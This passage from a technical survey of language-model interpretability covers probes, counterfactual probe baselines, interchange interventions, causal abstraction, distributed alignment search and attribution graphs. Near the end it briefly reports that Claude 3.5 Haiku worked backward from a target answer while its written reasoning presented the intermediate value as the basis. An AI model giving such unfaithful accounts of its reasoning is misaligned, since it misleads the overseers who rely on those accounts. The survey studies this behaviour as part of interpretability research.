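Depth also correlates with simpler properties of a statement. Premises appear word for word in the theory and derived conclusions usually don't, so a model that detects repeated text can separate depth 0 from the rest. "Fiona is green" is one step from the given fact and "Fiona is nice" is five, so a hidden state that tracks how surprising a statement is, or how hard it is to verify, would tend to vary with depth. The first baseline can't test these explanations because it doesn't include the theory. Simple word features are unlikely to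 help either, because they don't record whether a statement matches a line of the theory.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers ran the model separately for each statement. The vectors for "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is nice" come from different runs, so neither could have influenced the other. Because the probes rebuild the graph from these separate states, the experiment can't be evidence for implemented structure. It could at most support the claim that the model represents something about the graph. Zhong and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that their results don't imply explicit symbolic graphs.

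One result looks more like step-by-step computation, but growth in the size of the predictions could also produce it. The layer with the smallest error in predicted depth came earlier for shallow statements and later for deep ones, as it might if the model derived one conclusion after another through the layers. However, the training objective fixes only the order of the predicted depths, not their size. If the predictions simply grew from layer to layer, they would produce the same pattern by fitting small depths best in early layers and large depths best in late ones. In the earlier version, the plotted errors run to about 8 although the depths run only from 0 to 5, so the size of the predictions probably did drift.

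The scores rose with model size up to about 8 billion parameters, but versions of the same model trained to follow instructions or to reason scored only slightly higher than the base version. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models acquire this structural information in pretraining and that later training mostly changes how they produce output. This fits the view that the probes measure how well a model has processed the theory.

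### Separating what the model learned from what the probe learned

Jin and Rinard deal more rigorously with the probe's own contribution by using a causal model of the training data. They trained a 350-million-parameter language model from scratch on texts about a robot in an eight-by-eight grid. Each text gives the grid's initial and final states and a program of actions, such as "move" and "turn left", that leads from one to the other. The states in between are latent variables, which help explain the text but never appear in it. The probe has to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it is facing a rock after each action.

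A probe could succeed by executing the program itself, since the hidden states presumably record the actions. So Jin and Rinard train a second probe on the same hidden states to predict what would have happened if the actions had different meanings: "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. These alternative states are as hard to calculate as the real ones, but the training data gave the model no reason to track them. The measure of interest is the gap between the two probes:

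mediated accuracy = accuracy on the real states − accuracy on the alternative states

Jin and Rinard prove that the gap is a lower bound on the model's own contribution if the alternative meanings are a "valid baseline". For this, alternative states must be at least as easy to read from a model trained on the alternative meanings as real states are from the actual model. They must also be at least as easy to read from the actual model as real states would be from the model trained on the alternative meanings. Both conditions hold here by symmetry, because the two versions differ only in which action has which name.

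The results show how misleading raw accuracy can be. The most complex of three probes was about 51% accurate on the states after the sixth to tenth actions, which could occur as final states in training, and about 58% accurate on earlier and later states. But its mediated accuracy was about 15 percentage points on the first group and about 7 on the second, so much less of its success on the second group could be shown to come from the model.

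The result also depends on the baseline. Swapping only "turn left" and "turn right" reduced the gap to about zero, because the robot then usually follows a mirror image of its real path, which is just as easy to predict. Jin and Rinard say that a null result with one baseline is therefore not evidence against the model, and that one positive result is enough to show that it learned something.

A similar comparison for ProofWriter might keep the text and the hidden states but calculate the depths as if the adjectives in the rules were swapped, so that "cold people are green" counted as "young people are red". If a probe read these depths equally well, the hidden states might contain little information beyond the text. The proof that makes the robot comparison rigorous would be hard to apply here, because it depends on knowing what the training text would have been under other rules, and nobody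 knows that for a model trained on ordinary text. Even a positive result would not answer the second objection, because a model can learn a variable from its training data without using it for a given answer.

### Steering toward the correct graph

Zhong and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the encoded graph matters for answers. The first is a correlation between probe scores and correct answers. In the earlier version of the paper, they compared probe scores for 804 problems the model answered correctly, 230 it got wrong, and 862 it didn't finish within 1,024 tokens. Correct runs tended to have higher scores, though the groups' scores overlapped considerably. Problem difficulty could explain the correlation, since a short proof is easier to put in order and easier to get right.

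The later version tracks the scores as the model writes. Scores diverge between runs that end in right and wrong answers, and the average score for each version of Qwen3-4B predicts how often that version answers correctly. In one form of this test, the probe reads hidden states from the model's own mentions of the proof statements. People and models usually write premises before conclusions, so a statement's position in the text is a good guide to its depth. A run that has already written most of the correct proof also gives the probe more statements to connect, which may be the only reason the score rises before the answer appears.

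The second kind of evidence is an intervention. At chosen points in a run of Qwen3-4B, the researchers change the layer 21 hidden states of the tokens in the proof statements the model has written so far. The change is one small step that brings the three probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. The model then processes the text again with the change in place and continues writing.

Of 363 runs that were originally wrong, 47 came out right without steering, and 63, 71 and 73 did so under three steering settings, a gain of 16 to 26 correct answers. Among the runs that were originally right, 332 came out right without steering and 331, 336 and 334 with it, a net loss of at most one. Because these are totals, a setting with no net loss could still have made some right answers wrong and corrected others. Treating the steered and unsteered runs as independent samples puts the largest gain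 at about 2.6 standard errors and the smallest at about 1.7, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The experiment compared steering only with no steering, and the steering uses the correct graph. It changes only the hidden states of statements in the correct proof, so it gives the model information about which parts of its text matter. Changing those hidden states by the same amount in a random direction might also have helped by making the statements more prominent. A better comparison would be steering toward a graph with the same statements but shuffled arrows. If that worked equally well, the arrows would have contributed nothing. The experiment shows that these hidden states can influence the answer, but not that they do so by representing the links between statements.

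### Hidden states shaped like a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) found a more visible kind of graph in hidden states. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid, took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited. The model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. They averaged the hidden states for each word at layer 26 and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid.

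To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average hidden state for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly, and Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions. They also calculated how accuracy would rise if the model simply copied neighbours after seeing a word once or twice, but its actual accuracy followed a different curve.

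Arditi (2026) proposes in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying is enough after all. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, the units that move information between positions. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the hidden state of the next word. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This is always a valid step because the walk only moves between neighbours. Such copying could also improve gradually with more examples, so it need not follow the curve that Park and colleagues calculated.

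Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to 0.30, compared with about 0.85 for 32 random heads. The grid disappeared from the plot only when the previous-token heads were disabled, so it remained without the induction heads despite the drop in accuracy.

Arditi then reproduced the grid without a language model. The starting point was a random vector e_i for each of the 16 words, which gave a plot with no structure. Adding the average of its neighbours' vectors to each one was enough to make the grid appear:

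new e_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of i

Previous-token heads do something similar, because the word before "apple" in a walk is always one of its neighbours. The grid could therefore be a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it. Arditi acknowledges that real heads transform the information they copy, and that this account doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words even though the heads are active from the start.

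In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and structure learning operate together. They alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring of the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the hidden states, along separate directions. They say a copying circuit would blend the two. But mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs might also leave both shapes visible, because two unrelated arrangements of the same words tend to vary along different directions. Their version of the energy measure should fall as neighbours move closer together, but for the ring it rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones.

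Their interventions are more informative. They put the last word's hidden state from a grid context into a ring context, and in late layers this moved the predictions toward grid neighbours, even for pairs of words that had never occurred together in the ring context. These pairs could still have occurred in the grid context, so the transplanted state may have contained successors that the copying heads had already looked up. The researchers also added the average difference between grid and ring states to ring contexts, which recovered about 45% of the difference in predictions. Random vectors of the same size and vectors calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence than the proof steering that the direction of the change matters. It supports the idea that the hidden states contain a signal for which graph the context uses, which is much less information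 than a record of each connection. The steering also had more trouble with individual pairs of words that the context had not shown.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by simple copying. Each place on a hidden four-by-four grid produces one of four words at random, and the model receives only the words. The researchers withheld some transitions between words from the context and then tested the model on them. The model still favoured words from neighbouring places. A circuit that recalls which word followed which can't do this, because those pairs had never occurred in the context. The model must have used some similarity between words from the same place, perhaps that they tend to appear near the same words. This similarity is still a statistic of which words occur together, but the model can use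 it to infer connections it has not seen.

Such statistics may also explain geometry that models acquire in training. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the orderly arrangement of concepts of space, time and number to symmetries in how often words occur together. A ring of months could therefore form in the hidden states because texts mention neighbouring months together, whether or not the model uses the ring to reason about dates.

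Whether a model uses such a structure can depend on the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models which encode a graph from a random walk often can't apply it to a different task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adapts that task and finds that a few worked examples lead models to use what they encoded. The second paper counts a representation as a world model only if a probe can recover the relevant property from it and changing it changes the model's predictions.

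## Swapping internal states to test a proposed algorithm

To test for implemented structure, researchers can copy part of a hidden state from one run into another and check whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose a model solves two versions of the scores problem, one with a first-period score of 4 and a total of 9, and the other with a first-period score of 8 and a total of 18. A researcher suspects that a particular part of the hidden state holds the second-period score, and copies that part from the second run into the first. If the researcher is right, the model should now add 4 and 10 and answer 14. A model that merely repeated one of the original answers would give 9 or 18.

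This swap is called an interchange intervention. The base is the problem the model is working on, and the source is the problem that supplies the replacement state. Kudo and colleagues made a coarser swap when they replaced whole hidden states and looked for the other problem's answer. The theory of causal abstraction connects swaps of single variables to claims about which algorithm a network implements.

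### When an algorithm describes a network

The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. The algorithm is the high-level model, with a few meaningful variables. The network is the low-level model, in which every number it computes is a variable and the weights determine how each number depends on earlier ones.

Two maps connect the models. One, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as:

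τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation finishes. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention, then runs the algorithm with it. The two results must match for every intervention that ω covers. This requirement is demanding because it includes interventions on the states between input and output. If researchers could only change the input, the algorithm would have to do little more than give the same answers as the network.

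The usual form of the theory, constructive abstraction, gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and a function that translates the group's values into a value of that variable. The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such translation consists of ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that mean the same thing.

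### A small network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂, which record whether the first and second pairs match, and it answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

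Their hand-built network receives four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. It uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first hidden layer computes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second hidden layer computes:

- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- g₃ = h₁ + h₂ and g₄ = h₃ + h₄

The last layer has weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

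y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The output is therefore 0.01 when exactly one pair matches, and 0 otherwise.

The proposed translation assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. If the two units in a group are equal, the pair matches. The values (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean that it doesn't, and the translation ignores the second hidden layer. To test B₁, a researcher can run the network on the base (1, 1, 1, 0) and replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source (1, 0, 0, 0):

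| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₁ from "match" to "no match". B₂ is already "no match", so the two values are now equal and the algorithm outputs "yes". The network also outputs "yes", although it output "no" on both original inputs.

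Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted:

interchange accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output ÷ all swaps tested

The 16 possible inputs give 256 base-source pairs for testing B₁. The network uses h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, so all 256 swaps succeed and the accuracy is 100%.

Lower scores are harder to interpret. In half of the combinations, the base and the source agree on whether the first pair matches, so the algorithm predicts no change. Swaps that had no effect would therefore score 50%. A wrong translation that assigned only h₁ to B₁ and left out h₂ would score 69%, with 176 of the 256 swaps succeeding.

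### Changing coordinates

Groups of neurons work here because Geiger, Harding and Icard designed the network that way. Training usually spreads a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1:

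- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8

0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer contains the two inputs rotated by that angle. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable for each input, and a researcher assigns the first to h₁. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap. But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

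The network does hold both values, but each hidden unit mixes them. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then restores the original rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum, 1.88, gives the predicted "true". The network's weights are the same in both tests.

An invertible function that re-describes hidden states in this way is an alignment map. With a rotation R, the swap becomes:

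new h = R⁻¹(the part of R·h_base to keep + the part of R·h_source to swap in)

In a network with hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to learn it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a place in the network and a number of dimensions for each variable. A program then carries out many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to make the predicted outputs more probable, without changing the network's weights. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs, which made it practical for the language model Alpaca.

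### Results on trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the task of comparing pairs, with random vectors as the objects. It answered every test example correctly. They then searched for rotations that would match it to three algorithms. One makes both comparisons before answering, one makes only the comparison for the first pair as a separate step, and one merely stores the identity of the first object. The table gives the interchange accuracy for a network with 16 units per layer and the largest swaps they tried:

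| Proposed intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First comparison only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

In layer 1, the best accuracy without a learned rotation was 73% for both comparisons. So the first layer of the trained network contains two states that act like B₁ and B₂, but they don't coincide with groups of neurons. The low scores in later layers could mean that the network has already combined the comparisons, or that a rotation can no longer separate them.

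These figures come from the swaps used to learn the rotations, and each is the best of three attempts, which would be a serious weakness without a check on new examples. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and measured accuracy on swaps not used in training. With rotations, it found a similar pattern, including the large drop by the third layer.

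The algorithm with one comparison also scores well, but it describes the same process with one variable left out, so it isn't really a rival. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that different algorithms can also fit the same network.

A state could also score highly on a test for a comparison even if it stores the two objects rather than the result, because swapping both objects swaps the relation between them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore looked for the first object's identity in the part of the hidden state that they had matched to the first comparison. Accuracy was about 51%, which suggests that this part holds the result of the comparison rather than the objects.

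The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first sentence's word implies the second's, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. Interchange accuracy at layer 9 reached 100%. But the part of that layer matched to the relation between the words could be split into separate parts for the two words, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. BERT apparently stored both words there and computed their relation in later layers.

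A swap can therefore mislead a researcher in the same way as a probe that combines traces of the inputs. In the scores problem, swapping a state that held only copies of the 4 and the 25% could change the total exactly as if the state held the increase.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A rotation can isolate a variable only if the network stores it in its own direction or set of directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store information this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some this way. Counterexamples can refute the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, but finding one feature stored as a direction gives little reason to expect the same of another feature or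 model.

Some apparent counterexamples arise because researchers looked for the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes of a network trained on the board game Othello were only 62% to 75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white. Accuracy reached 99% when researchers trained the probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Similarly, a swap might fail because the proposed algorithm has the wrong variables, even if the network stores its own variables linearly.

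Other cases depend on what "linear" means. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues count this against the strong version, because no single direction captures a circle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider it compatible with linearity, because the circle lies in a plane. Their definition is more useful for alignment search, because a rotation can isolate the plane and a researcher can then swap it as a whole.

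A rotation doesn't work in every case. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that record which symbol occurred in a vector's direction and where it occurred in the vector's size. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, and no rotation can separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly. This somewhat supports using rotations, but most searches have looked only for linear variables. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is almost certainly false for language models, but that directions approximate some features well.

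Yao and colleagues also point out that the direction that best reads a variable may not be the direction that changes it. A researcher therefore can't rely on a good probe to find what to swap. For example, suppose a network stores two values, a and b, as h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b. To read a, a probe must calculate h₁ − h₂. To increase a by 1, a researcher must add 1 to h₁ and leave h₂ unchanged.

### What a successful swap adds to a probe

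Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for comparing pairs. One variable records whether the first pair matches, and a second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies the second variable. A probe could read the first variable perfectly, but swapping its value would not change the output, so the proposed algorithm's prediction would fail whenever the swap should have changed the answer. A successful swap is evidence that the network uses the state and that changing it has the effect the algorithm predicts. Swapping states is therefore much closer to a test of implemented structure than measuring a rise in uncertainty after hiding some text.

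The evidence applies only to an algorithm that somebody chose beforehand. The search finds the best match for that algorithm but can't generate a better algorithm.

Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on the maps, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network. Limiting the maps to rotations still leaves some freedom. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied their method to untrained networks that performed at chance, interchange accuracy stayed near 50% in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Researchers should therefore compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same size.

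Searches that use rotations can still fail to isolate a proposed variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a search for the carry in four-digit addition, using problem pairs in which a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, interchange accuracy was 1.6% for one version of the model and 12.5% for the other. Every swap should have changed the answer, so swaps with no effect would have scored 0%. These figures therefore aren't comparable with the 50% baseline for comparing pairs. The models might still have used a carry, stored somewhere else or in a form the search could not isolate.

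A rotation that works on the problems used to find it may fail on others, and Geiger, Harding and Icard regard this as a growing risk as search methods become more powerful. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in another currency. Success on such variants is better evidence for a general algorithm than a higher score on the original problems.

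Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers must decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call an algorithm an approximate abstraction if a chosen measure of agreement exceeds a chosen cutoff. One such measure, interchange accuracy, averages over swaps, so a score of 90% could come from scattered errors or from an algorithm that fails on every problem of one kind. Beckers and colleagues (2019) use the largest disagreement instead of the average, which would expose the second case.

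Interchange accuracy also compares only final outputs, whereas the full definition requires the intermediate variables to match as well. This matters little for comparing pairs, because B₁ and B₂ don't influence each other. But in the scores problem, the increase affects the total through the second-period score. To test that link directly, a researcher would have to swap the increase and check whether the state for the second-period score changes with it. Swapping the increase again while holding the second-period score fixed should then leave the total unchanged.

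## Tracing multi-step paths inside models

Swapping one variable tests one point in a proposed algorithm. To find out whether a model follows a whole path, researchers also have to trace how its internal states affect one another between the question and the answer.

Such experiments can support three different findings. If changing part of the hidden state changes the model's total in the scores problem, that part lies on a path to the answer, though it could hold almost any information. If setting it to the state for a second-period score of 10 makes the model answer 14, the path also carries the second-period score. Even then, the model may not normally rely on the path. It might usually multiply the first-period score by 2.25 and use the second-period score only when an experimenter changes it. Testing for normal reliance requires another experiment, such as disabling the path and checking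 whether ordinary answers get worse, although backup components may then take over.

### A graph learned in training

The clearest results come from small networks trained on data with a known graph. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, generate sequences from a graph that the network is never given. Each position has at most one parent, which is an earlier position, and the parent's token sets the probabilities for the child's token. The graph is the same for every sequence but the table of probabilities changes, so the network has to learn the graph in training and estimate the table from each sequence.

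Suppose position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of position 4, and position 3 is the parent of position 5. The sequence is A, B, B, C, A, B, and the network has to predict a child of the final B. Position 4, which holds C, and position 5, which holds A, each have a B as their parent, so the natural estimate is half C and half A.

Two attention layers are enough to calculate this. In the first, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends to every position whose copied token matches its own, and averages the tokens there.

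Nichani and colleagues prove that training finds this solution. Training adjusts attention from one position to another according to how much the earlier token reveals about the later one. They measure this with a form of mutual information, which is 0 when the two tokens are independent:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x)P(y) · [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) − 1]²

The push on attention to the parent is proportional to this quantity, apart from a small error. The push on attention to any other earlier token is at most the average of that token's information and the parent's. Other tokens are connected to the position only through its parent, so they reveal less about it. Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest, until the position attends almost entirely to its parent.

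The theorem covers a simplified network in which Nichani and colleagues fix most of the weights in the pattern the solution needs and train the two remaining blocks one after the other. They also assume long sequences and unlimited data. In experiments, networks without the fixed pattern learned the same solution. When positions had several parents, different attention heads learned different parents, but there is no proof for that case.

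This is unusually strong evidence of a learned causal graph, because researchers can read each position's parent from the weights and the predictions depend on that parent. However, the network uses the graph only to decide which pairs of tokens to count, and doesn't pass a value along several arrows in a row. One graph also applies to the whole training set, whereas each mathematics problem has a different dependency graph for its solution, which a model has to work out from the text.

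### Finding a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the directed edges of a new random binary tree with 16 nodes, then a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The first step requires several steps of inference, because the network must find which branch leads to the goal before it writes anything.

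Suppose the tree includes the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 3→5 and 5→9, and the goal is 9. In its first layer, the network combines the two ends of each arrow, so the position that holds the 9 also records the 5. It also copies the goal to the last position. Each later layer finds the arrow that ends at the current node and adds the node where that arrow starts, moving from 9 to 5, then to 3, then to 1. The network then writes 3, the node just below the root on this path. With six layers, it can climb up to five arrows.

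To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance from the goal. If the head contributes only the identity of that node, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five arrows, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, on a scale where 0% is random guessing.

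A head with no effect on the output would also pass this test, because the predicted result is no change. Some heads must matter, since only attention can carry information about the arrows to the last position. But swapping in a different node and getting the different step that follows from it would be more direct evidence that the path carries the predicted value.

For longer paths, the network also uses positions it no longer needs, such as those of commas, to climb from other nodes at the same time, and then joins the partial paths at the last position. Replacing the hidden states at these extra positions had no effect on paths of up to four arrows, almost none at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The last two layers also favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a good guess when the goal is far away, but it does not involve searching for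 the goal. The network therefore reaches its 99.7% accuracy with at least two ways of choosing a step, and how much it relies on climbing depends on the distance to the goal.

Even when the network climbs the tree, it computes the path in the opposite order to the one it writes. It writes 1, 3, 5, 9, but finds the 3 by working back from 9 to 5 to 3. A graph drawn from the written path would therefore show the tree's arrows correctly but reverse the order of the computation.

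Later theoretical work covers what networks can do with and without written steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer network can learn to find paths in trees, including trees it has never seen, if it writes out its steps. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many steps a network can follow. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer network solved every three-step problem but only 46.1% of four-step problems and 25.1% of five-step ones. The theory predicts that this network can manage four steps only when the facts appear in certain orders. If each layer after the first followed only one step, the network could manage only two, so it probably combines partial results in parallel.

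### Building an attribution graph

Nobody knows the correct graph for a large language model, so researchers have to propose one from the model's activity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, developed at the AI company Anthropic. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

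Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position separately. Individual neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, made of features that are usually inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They train the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

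Replacing the original model's MLPs in this way produces the replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, after the easiest prompts were excluded. To match the original more closely, the researchers build a separate version for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

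The attribution graph describes this version for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each arrow has a strength:

strength of the arrow from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

With attention fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to the input that determines how active it is.

The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that contribute little to the output. It takes the size of every arrow, rescales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix A. The entries of A² then measure paths of two arrows, those of A³ measure paths of three, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is:

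B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves about a tenth of the original nodes, which together explain about 20% less of the behaviour than the full set. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers group related features by hand to make the diagram readable.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, these two groups promote "Austin".

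Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. They then found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

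This is an interchange intervention on features. It is good evidence that the path carries the predicted value, because merely disrupting the path would not favour "Sacramento".

The swap doesn't show how much the model relies on Texas when nobody intervenes. The graph also contains direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, as it would if the model had memorised an association between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes of some kind on almost every prompt. Their interventions are also strong, since suppressing a feature means setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. The swap therefore shows only that the Texas path can override the direct route under a strong enough intervention. To measure the path's normal influence, a researcher could change Dallas to Oakland in the prompt while holding the Texas features at their usual values. The answer "Austin" would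 mean that the two-step path dominates, while "Sacramento" would mean that the direct route does.

In addition problems, a state can lie on the expected path without carrying a neatly predictable value. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the last-digit features disrupts the last-digit route and leaves the estimate mostly intact, as the graph predicts. Suppressing the 6 makes the model answer 98, as though it had added 9 to itself in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but the model answers 91.

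None of these routes is the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying a 1. If the model wrote out that method, the written steps would be correct and have a clear dependency graph, but the graph would not match these internal routes.

The direction of influence inside a model can also differ from the direction its output suggests, as it did in the network that searched trees. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku already had a target answer and worked backward from it to choose an intermediate value, but its written reasoning presented that value as the basis for the answer.

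### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes chosen from that quarter. Even in these cases, they say, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path that reaches one can't be traced back further. The graph treats attention as fixed, so it can show that information moved from one position to another but not why.

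A path of several arrows is less certain than a single arrow. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an indirect effect predicted by the graph may not exist in the original model. Some of their checks can't detect this. When they intervene over a range of layers, they hold the activity within that range fixed, so effects on features there automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

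Ameisen and colleagues measured the agreement more broadly and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same changes in the original and replacement models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short connections than for long chains.

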